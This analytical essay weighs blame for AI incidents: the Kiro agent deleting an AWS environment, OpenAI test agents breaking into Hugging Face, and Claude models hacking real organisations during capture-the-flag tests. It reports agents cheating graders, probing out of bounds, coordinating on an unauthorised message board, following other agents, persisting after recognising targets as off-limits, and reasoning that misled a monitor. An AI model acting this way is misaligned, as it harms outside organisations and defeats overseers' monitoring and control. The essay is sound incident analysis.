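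Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This is a better argument because it compares the agent with other ways of doing the same work. Figures supporting it would considerably weaken the case against Kiro, but Amazon hasn't published any, and rare accidents are hard to compare. Suppose engineers working by hand cause one outage in every 10,000 changes and agents cause two. After 5,000 changes by agents, there would still be a 37% chance of having seen no outage. Similarly, one or two reported outages aren't enough to conclude that agents are worse.

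### Permissions, review and the agent's choice

The but-for test is clearest for permissions. If the role had not allowed deletion of the environment, Kiro could not have deleted it, so Amazon is right to call the misconfigured role a cause. It is less clear that this was "user error", because the engineer who ran Kiro may not have been the one who set up the role.

Peer review probably also passes the test. According to the Financial Times, AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers in both incidents didn't need approval. A colleague who saw a plan to delete a live system would most likely have objected. But if AWS let engineers skip the review when they used an agent, the gap was in the company's process, and calling it the engineer's mistake would be unfair.

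Whether Kiro's choice made a difference depends on the alternatives. If the task could only be done by rebuilding the environment, a careful engineer would have deleted it too, and Kiro's choice made no difference. If a small edit would have been enough, the outage would not have happened without both Kiro's choice and the permissions. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, says that Kiro ran a "teardown-and-replace" using CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds systems from written templates, but gives no source for this. If it is true, Kiro followed a procedure that is reasonable on a test system but disruptive on one in use by customers.

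Kiro's authorisation requests were another possible safeguard. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports Amazon's statement that Kiro makes these requests by default before taking any action, and that users configure what it may do. Amazon has not said whether this safeguard operated in December. If the engineer read the plan and approved it, the outage was mostly operator error. If somebody had turned the requests off, the outage depended on both that setting and Kiro's choice of action. If Kiro was supposed to ask and went ahead without asking, the product was defective. The senior employee's remark about agents working without intervention suggests, but does not establish, that the requests were off.

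### The missing facts

A public report could settle most of this if it included the exact instruction and Kiro's log. The same deletion would lead to very different conclusions if the instruction were "Rebuild this environment" rather than "correct the labels on this page." The log would show which commands Kiro ran, which other options it considered and whether it had any indication that customers were using the system. An agent's written reasoning may not show why it made its choice, but it would at least show whether a less destructive option came up.

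The most useful evidence would be how often Kiro deletes the environment in similar cases. Amazon could copy the environment, give Kiro the same instruction and permissions 300 times, and count the deletions. Ninety deletions would show a strong tendency, while none would mean the true rate is probably below 1%. Amazon could then reword the instruction, try a different agent, and give the same job to a few engineers who hadn't heard about the outage.

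Even a low rate matters when a company uses many agents. Goldberg (2026) says in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of a new Amazon product that imitates AWS on a developer's computer.

Amazon may already have some of the answers. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* describes the company's standard procedure for analysing an incident and preventing a repeat, and Amazon said in its February statement that it uses this procedure for incidents of any size.

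Without a public report, others have filled in the details, and some have made the opposite mistake of blaming the AI for more than the evidence supports. The blog post *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) states as fact that Kiro acted "without asking for permission first." An AI-generated database entry, OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes," although even the newspaper's sources said that engineers had allowed it to make changes.

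### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses several well-known accidents and their media coverage to develop the idea of people taking the blame for systems they barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator," in the words of EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

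Calling the outage "user error" does direct blame towards the people around Kiro and away from a product that Amazon sells. But Elish's idea applies only if the engineer had little control, and that depends on what happened to the authorisation requests. An engineer who approved the deletion, or deliberately turned the requests off, had quite a lot of control.

Such an engineer would still have been working under pressure from the company. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week and tracked adoption closely. Skipping checks is also common elsewhere. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. A company can expect failures if it relies on a check that about half of developers sometimes skip.

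Quinn argues that Amazon sacrificed its engineers' reputations to protect its AI tools, and says AWS is normally good at owning up to its failures. Amazon did own up to a much larger outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and affected Snapchat and Venmo among others. It blamed a bug in its automation software. Quinn would say that Amazon admits to faults in ordinary software but not in AI. Amazon could answer that it correctly identified the cause each time. Without the internal report, outsiders can't tell which is right.

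### "Human error" as a starting point

Accident researchers object more generally to explanations that end with somebody's mistake. Blumen's *How, Not Why* introduces software engineers to the "new view of human error," which grew out of studies of how complex systems fail. Investigators who take this view ask why the action seemed sensible to the person at the time and why the system let it do so much damage, whereas those who take the older view stop once they find the mistake.

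The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein makes a related criticism of Amazon's terminology in Surfing Complexity's *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025). The name implies that errors cause incidents and that a review exists to find and fix them. Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026) explains Hochstein's objection that working systems are full of defects that never cause an outage, so finding a defect afterwards doesn't fully explain what happened. If the engineer's role had been too broad for weeks, Cost Explorer had worked normally during that time, so something else changed in December. The task and Kiro's response to it are the obvious places to look.

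Stopping the analysis at "AI error" would be just as inadequate as stopping at "user error", because it would leave out why the agent had access to a live system.

AWS makes this argument to its own customers in *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis*, which calls it bad practice to identify only human errors without adding training or automation that could prevent them. Amazon followed this advice in practice by adding training and safeguards, although its public explanation went no further than user error.

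### What Amazon changed

The safeguards Amazon has named are staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder thinks these don't fit well with the claim of simple user error. They suggest that the problem was bigger than one person's mistake, because a company doesn't normally change a rule for everyone if it thinks the rule was fine. But they fit Amazon's explanation about access controls quite well, and they don't show that Kiro was at fault, because a second reviewer can catch a mistyped command as easily as an agent's bad plan.

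Amazon did not mention any change to Kiro itself in its statement. Perhaps nothing was wrong with it. But if Kiro does delete environments too readily, Amazon's internal review rule does not protect a customer who runs it with broad permissions and no approval step.

A few weeks later, Amazon gave a similar explanation for problems on its shopping website. In March 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that stopped customers from checking out. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them.

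Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki." Yet Amazon also said in the same statement that "the cause was unrelated to AI." These claims are hard to reconcile, because better advice from the tool would probably have prevented the error.

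That still doesn't make it a model-originated failure. If the wiki page plainly gave the wrong instructions, an engineer reading it directly might have made the same mistake. If the tool's advice went beyond what the page supported, part of the error came from the tool. Comparing the page with the advice would show which happened, but Amazon has published neither.

Amazon's retail business then began a 90-day "code safety reset." The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated checks for critical changes. These apply to code however it was written, so they are weak evidence of what Amazon thinks of its AI tools. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, describes reports that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing this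 rule. It would be stronger evidence, because it would mean that managers saw a risk in the AI tools themselves, beyond the ordinary risk of giving people too much access.

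## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next six weeks, the two companies and a team of outside researchers gave several quite different explanations for the break-in. The evidence on cause is much better than it was for Kiro because OpenAI published a long report and let the researchers read what its agents had written while they worked, whereas Amazon never published its internal report. However, OpenAI still decided which questions the researchers could ask.

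### From unknown attacker to misaligned model

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before anyone there knew where the agents came from. It describes a weekend intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system." The company guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

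No one was behind this break-in, although both guesses treat it as misuse. That assumption was sensible, since break-ins usually have somebody behind them. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

In a notice on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Agents running on these models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in widely used software, and in each, a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). In the paper that introduced the test, the best model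 solved 157 tasks.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and turned off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous activity. The notice described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and going to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal." On this account, the goal was OpenAI's own, and the models merely pursued it too hard.

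In the alignment chapter of its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes the incident as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes part of that behaviour to how it trained the models. A shorter companion piece, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed."

On the same day, two staff members of METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research published their own findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

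### "It did what it was told"

Many commentators had concluded in July that the AI did what it was asked to do. Mogull (2026) wrote for the Cloud Security Alliance in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* that the AI went rogue "to achieve its defined objective." Kervin (2026) wrote in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* that "nobody told them not to."

Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* gives a fuller version of the argument. Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI safety company Conscium, told the magazine that "models don't have intent; humans have the intent." Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, blamed the test, whose designers rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed some of the usual controls and underestimated the models. Buckley compared this to sending a dog to fetch a ball with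 the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there, and nobody would say it had gone rogue.

Much of this account is right. Nothing published suggests that the models were hostile to Hugging Face, and the goal of passing the test came from OpenAI. The company had also deliberately made the models more willing to hack, so some hacking was foreseeable.

But the claim that the agents did what they were told is stronger, because it means that the instructions account for the break-in. According to METR, the instructions told each agent to attack its target through one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. Someone defending the claim could reply that this rule covered only the answer an agent submitted, not everything it did along the way, and that good hackers are supposed to ignore the expected route. That is an arguable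 reading of the instructions' literal wording.

The amplifier view explains less well what anybody wanted. OpenAI ran the test to measure how well its models could exploit particular flaws, and an agent that gets its answer from another company's servers reveals nothing about that. Toyama's amplifier would have given OpenAI more of what it wanted, but these agents spoiled the measurement. The comparison with the dog is also weak because a dog doesn't know the park is out of bounds.

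### What the agents wrote

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% quickly took part, some perhaps only briefly. Some of the agents that didn't join had finished running before the attack began, so not joining didn't necessarily mean refusing.

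Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of recognition, so they can't say how common it was across all 700. But they found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test.

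An agent's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted. This was also a problem in the Kiro case, but it matters less here. If an agent writes that Hugging Face is off limits and then attacks it, its motive may be unclear, but "it didn't know" is not a good explanation.

Some agents refused to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and adding, "We won't." Others had odd limits. When one agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the email as social engineering, the hacker's term for manipulating people, even though agents on the board were already using other people's login details.

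METR also used AI to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators had no time to check the sorting closely.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
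| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer is the program that marks the test. OpenAI said in its July notice that the agents wanted the answers, and in its August report it still describes them as looking for solutions online. METR thinks most were more interested in how the scorer worked, because many had decided their task had no legitimate solution and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

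The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Most agents on the board already had an answer that would have passed. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. They were trying to satisfy a scorer they had inferred from the paper, and they went on attacking a real company to learn more about that scorer, so it isn't quite true that they did whatever the test rewarded.

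A quarter of the sampled agents were, in a sense, following instructions, but the instructions came from other agents. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. OpenAI lists adopting goals from other agents as one of four patterns of misalignment behind the incident, along with reward hacking, persisting at tasks that look impossible, and unauthorised communication.

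None of the agents alerted a human. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six that had considered it.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's evidence from training is the most direct sign that the models contributed something of their own to the incident. The company used AI to search the models' written reasoning from earlier training runs for similar behaviour, and it gives two examples.

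In the first, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward. In the second, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time from there and also received a positive reward. Each reward made the model slightly more likely to work this way.

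Cheating became more common during the training runs behind the incident, as did what OpenAI calls out-of-bounds probing, in which an agent explores and exploits the systems around its task. This happened especially when the tools the agent was supposed to use were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says it runs too many to catch them all. Most of the cheating was mundane, such as looking up answers on public websites. OpenAI also admits that the boundary of acceptable behavior is hard to draw, since users sometimes want a capable agent to find unexpected shortcuts.

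The message board seems to have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised a substitute during training, and training reinforced that too. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour spread from training in which collaboration was allowed, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

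This changes the comparison with the dog again, because OpenAI had, without meaning to, been giving the dog treats for leaving the garden.

OpenAI shows that the behaviour earned rewards and grew, as one would expect if the rewards caused the growth, but it has not published a training run without those rewards for comparison. It says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to the model's behaviour in the test. All the figures come from OpenAI, though a company looking to excuse itself would have little reason to invent evidence that its own training taught a model to cheat.

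Two commentators had anticipated parts of this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense doing what it was told, but argues that it was still misaligned. NYU's *What Went Wrong* summarises Justin Cappos's view that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless developers explicitly train them not to. OpenAI's findings are somewhat worse than Cappos's rule suggests, because the company had strengthened this tendency as well as failing to train it away.

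### Broken tasks, missing safeguards and early warnings

None of this excuses the people involved. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR reports that agents usually looked for ways to cheat after getting an impossible task, and that this is how they found the board.

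An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, and the two sets of figures don't match. METR cites an estimate by the test's designers that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw, which would be at least 269 tasks, well above 198. Either the estimate is too high, or models had previously passed some impossible tasks without using the specified flaw. The second explanation is quite possible, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how a task was passed.

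Neither OpenAI nor the test's designers meant to set impossible tasks, but OpenAI did decide how long the agents could keep trying. It gave some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

Besides the classifiers, OpenAI left out of the test the instructions and automatic review that it uses in its products, and the monitoring of written reasoning that it applied to many other internal runs. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, says she doesn't think the test environment was ever truly sealed off, because it let agents download software through another service.

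Alerts help only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI had received some before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced that alarm to agents taking ExploitGym and decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team incidentally cleared the message board while making repairs. The leaders handling the outage didn't know what the board was or why it mattered, and the tests resumed. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

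These warnings make it hard to call the behaviour an "outlier scenario", OpenAI's phrase for a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The scale does seem to have been exceptional, but agents had been improvising message boards since May. Fortune (2026) reports that METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating so often that METR could not measure the model's abilities with confidence. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while." Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests.

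The warnings also make a responsibility gap unlikely. OpenAI may not have been able to predict an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but it had seen its agents cheat, communicate and reach the internet against its wishes, and it could have stopped the test. That is enough to make the company responsible, whether the failure began in the model or in the setup.

### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model taking ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the company found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products instead of the brief, generic instructions used in research tests. The product instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

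This is the best evidence in the case for the tool framing. Changing the setup removes more than 99% of the bad behaviour, which is one half of the but-for test. Kervin's complaint, that nobody had told the agents not to do this, therefore looks much stronger. OpenAI ran the test without available instructions that would probably have prevented most of the bad behaviour.

Most of the attempts may have needed both this model and this setup, as with the invented deletions, so the model didn't necessarily contribute less than 1%. A model that attacks outside companies unless its instructions encourage it to stay within bounds has a dangerous tendency, which good instructions restrain but don't remove.

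A hundredfold drop may also leave a substantial problem when a company runs so many agents. If one run in 100 tried to break into an outside system, 20,000 runs would produce 200 attempts, and a hundredfold drop would still leave two. One agent started the main message board, and hundreds then joined it. Fewer would presumably have joined under the product instructions, but OpenAI has not reported testing this with many agents running together.

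The chapter doesn't name the model OpenAI used for this measurement. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, but OpenAI locked that model away after the incident, so it may have used a different one for the measurement. A figure measured on GPT-5.6 Sol might not apply to a more persistent model.

The other half of the but-for test requires changing the model while keeping the impossible tasks and the missing safeguards. OpenAI has published no such comparison. The 95% to 5% split among the attackers can't replace it, because the more active model may have had more runs. The training records come closer because they, in effect, compare an earlier version of a model with a later one, and the later version probed out of bounds more often. Unless the training tasks also changed, the difference came from what the model had learned.

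The evidence supports calling this a failure that originated in the models but also had serious human causes. The setup explains why agents got stuck and why nobody stopped them, but not why so many of the stuck agents attacked a company that some of them had correctly identified as off limits, while a few in the same position declined.

OpenAI's fixes fit that conclusion. It strengthened the isolation of its test environments and now requires monitoring for its more capable models. Those changes would be enough if the setup were the only problem, but OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. New graders reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and other exercises teach models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Amazon, by contrast, did not mention any change to Kiro.

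### What the outside investigators could not examine

METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed to the misaligned behaviour. Six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the one about the test.

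The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how OpenAI could correct it, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not assess the safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. They could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems.

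The outsiders could therefore examine how the test contributed to the failure, but not how the training did. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was protecting its models, since OpenAI itself published unflattering evidence about the training. But nobody independent has checked that evidence. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their agreement did not cover confirming its claims.

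OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. It cut some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They were not paid, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

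The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, far too little time to read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they say they couldn't rule it out. This problem probably affects the counts of messages and participants less than the summaries of motive, which depend more on the model's judgement.

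The investigators also couldn't run the research model themselves. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would still attack if given a solvable task or clearer instructions. As long as OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy, somebody could still run those tests in a properly sealed environment.

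## Three break-ins by Claude models during tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. It found six runs in which one of its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic at first blamed the break-ins mainly on a faulty test setup. Six weeks later, after replaying parts of the incidents, it concluded that the models had also reasoned badly and acted recklessly.

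Anthropic made the models, commissioned the tests and wrote both accounts, so it is as much a party to this case as Amazon and OpenAI were to theirs. But it also put different models into the same situation, which neither Amazon nor OpenAI reported doing. This comparison is the half of the but-for test missing from the Hugging Face case.

### The six runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the runs as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information. Irregular, a testing firm, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither company noticed until July, though the earliest run was in April.

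| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems installed | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
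| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application after losing contact with its assigned target | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considered the first incident the most serious, because Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. One of the 15 systems in the second incident belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to go further into the company's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

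### The case for an operational failure

Anthropic judged the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure", meaning a mistake in how people built or ran the test, than to an alignment failure, which comes from misalignment in the model. It acknowledged that the line between the two isn't sharp.

Much of the argument depends on the false statement about internet access. Designers of hacking tests often add realistic details, so a convincing website doesn't prove that a company exists. If the organisers had told a person that the network was sealed, that person might have attacked the company too. Anthropic's statement also only described the test, and nobody had told the models to stay off the internet or listed the systems they were allowed to attack.

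The task also called for an attack. If a client sends a locksmith to the wrong address and the locksmith opens the neighbour's door, most people would blame the client. That comparison fits the early part of each run well, but it fits less well after the point where the locksmith would have read the neighbour's name on the door and carried on.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. In all six runs, the model stayed focused on finding the hidden information. This rules out the most alarming explanation, but a failure can originate in the model without a private goal, as the goblins did. A model can also contribute to a harm by doing its assigned task with too little care for other people.

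Anthropic partly conceded this in July. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package and spent hundreds of steps trying to get one, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. Early in the run, it had written that publishing on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." Anthropic said that the model's efforts to get an account "fall short of ideal behavior" whatever it believed, and that it would focus more training on the problem.

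### Why the July comparison proves little

All three models were given the same false statement, so their different responses in the table look like evidence about the models. Opus 4.7 was the oldest and the internal model the newest. Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that the comparison was not controlled and that it would need more tests to be confident.

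The warning was justified because each model faced a different scenario, with different clues. Opus 4.7 had found a company with the right name, which gave it some reason to think the company was part of the exercise. The internal model had found a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. Perhaps Opus 4.7 would also have stopped if it had found that account.

Two of the three models also had only one run each, too few to reveal a tendency. Opus 4.7 had four runs, but all in the same scenario with the same misleading name, so they are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic selected all six runs because a break-in had happened, which excluded any run in which a model noticed the open connection and left it alone. The six runs therefore can't show how often each model behaves well.

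### Misconfiguration in the news

Some journalists repeated the operational explanation without the qualifications. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic blamed its testing setup and oversight, and that each model was "operating as intended". The second claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's criticism of Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* attributed the models' behaviour to the misunderstanding over internet access. It reported that the internal model had stopped, but not that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company and continued.

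ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) made the opposite mistake. It described "self-directed cyberattacks" and quoted Anthropic as saying that its models had "broken out" of an isolated environment, words Anthropic had used only about OpenAI's models. Anthropic's own models had gone through a connection that people left open. ABC did report, however, that older models had carried on after seeing evidence that they were on the real internet.

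### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, kept operational failure as an explanation but added two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Anthropic revised its account more fully on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed." It now had other evidence, mostly from restarting a model partway through an incident, sometimes after editing what the model could see.

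The results for Mythos 5 were the worst. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model what it had seen during the incident, one piece at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. The model could recognise the evidence, but during the task it mostly explained it away.

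Anthropic then replayed the test from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead with the attack in about 45% of replays either way. If it had attacked because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks less frequent.

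When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The facts did affect its conduct, but it needed far more proof than a careful person would before giving up an attack that it had itself called unacceptable on the real internet.

None of this establishes that Mythos 5 was lying. Tools for reading its internal activity found possible signs of doubts it had not written down, but Anthropic considers the results inconclusive. The fault lay in how the model handled the evidence, whether it deceived its readers or just reasoned badly.

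The same reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses another Claude model to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Investigators who rely on a model's own explanation of an accident risk making the same error, as Anthropic had in July.

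### The same moment with a different model

To see how much depended on the model, Anthropic took a critical moment from each incident and let other Claude models choose the next step. The request, the open connection and the evidence stayed the same. These are the approximate shares of replays in which each model did not go ahead:

| Moment taken from | Model in the incident | Opus 5 (newer) | Mythos 5.1 (newer) |
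|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 incident | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal model incident | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 incident | 17% | 48% | 82% |

With the setup fixed, changing the model changed the outcome a great deal. The evidence in July had only suggested this. The middle row also shows how much the result depends on which model is substituted. An investigator who replaced the internal model with Opus 5 would conclude that the model made no difference, while one who replaced it with Mythos 5.1 would conclude that it made a large difference.

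Each replay covered only one step, and the newer models continued from another model's actions and reasoning. A model starting from the beginning might never have reached that point, or might have reached it with different beliefs about the situation.

Anthropic therefore also built new simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, and ran each model from the start. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These percentages are probably too high, because the program running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right to think they were in a simulation, which makes their actions harder to judge. But the same conditions applied to all the models, and Mythos 5's rate was still much higher.

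The tests also undermine the hopeful suggestion made in July about more advanced models. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the original three, did something severely harmful in 22% of the simulated runs, somewhat less often than its successors and far less often than the newer Mythos 5. The internal model's good conduct also seems to have been partly luck. When Anthropic restarted it from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

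Even with that figure, the internal model might eventually have stopped. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would more likely than not have stopped within about 130 actions. But if a model that ignores the evidence once tends to keep ignoring it, it might never have stopped. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### What a better setup would have prevented

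A sealed network would have prevented all these break-ins, and Anthropic still calls the configuration error their "proximate cause". Some smaller changes would also have helped. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model took some action against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the business was long established made almost no difference, because the model already thought the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read information. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

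This is fairly good evidence for the tool framing. Opus 4.7 seems to have attacked because it thought it had permission, and one sentence from Anthropic would have corrected that. But the model considered ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked it what the target was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the target was a real company unconnected with the exercise. A human security tester with that much doubt would be expected to check first.

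The internal model's incident began when the test automatically shut down the machine the model was supposed to attack. The model then had an impossible task and no approved way to give up. Anthropic reran the test from around the time the model lost its target, adding a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty. The model used the command within four turns in every replay.

The test setup played an even larger part in a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to end the exercise with a command provided for this, but the command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also reached a third party's machine, took control of it and read one person's private information. Anthropic's first search missed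 this run, and the company found it later while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

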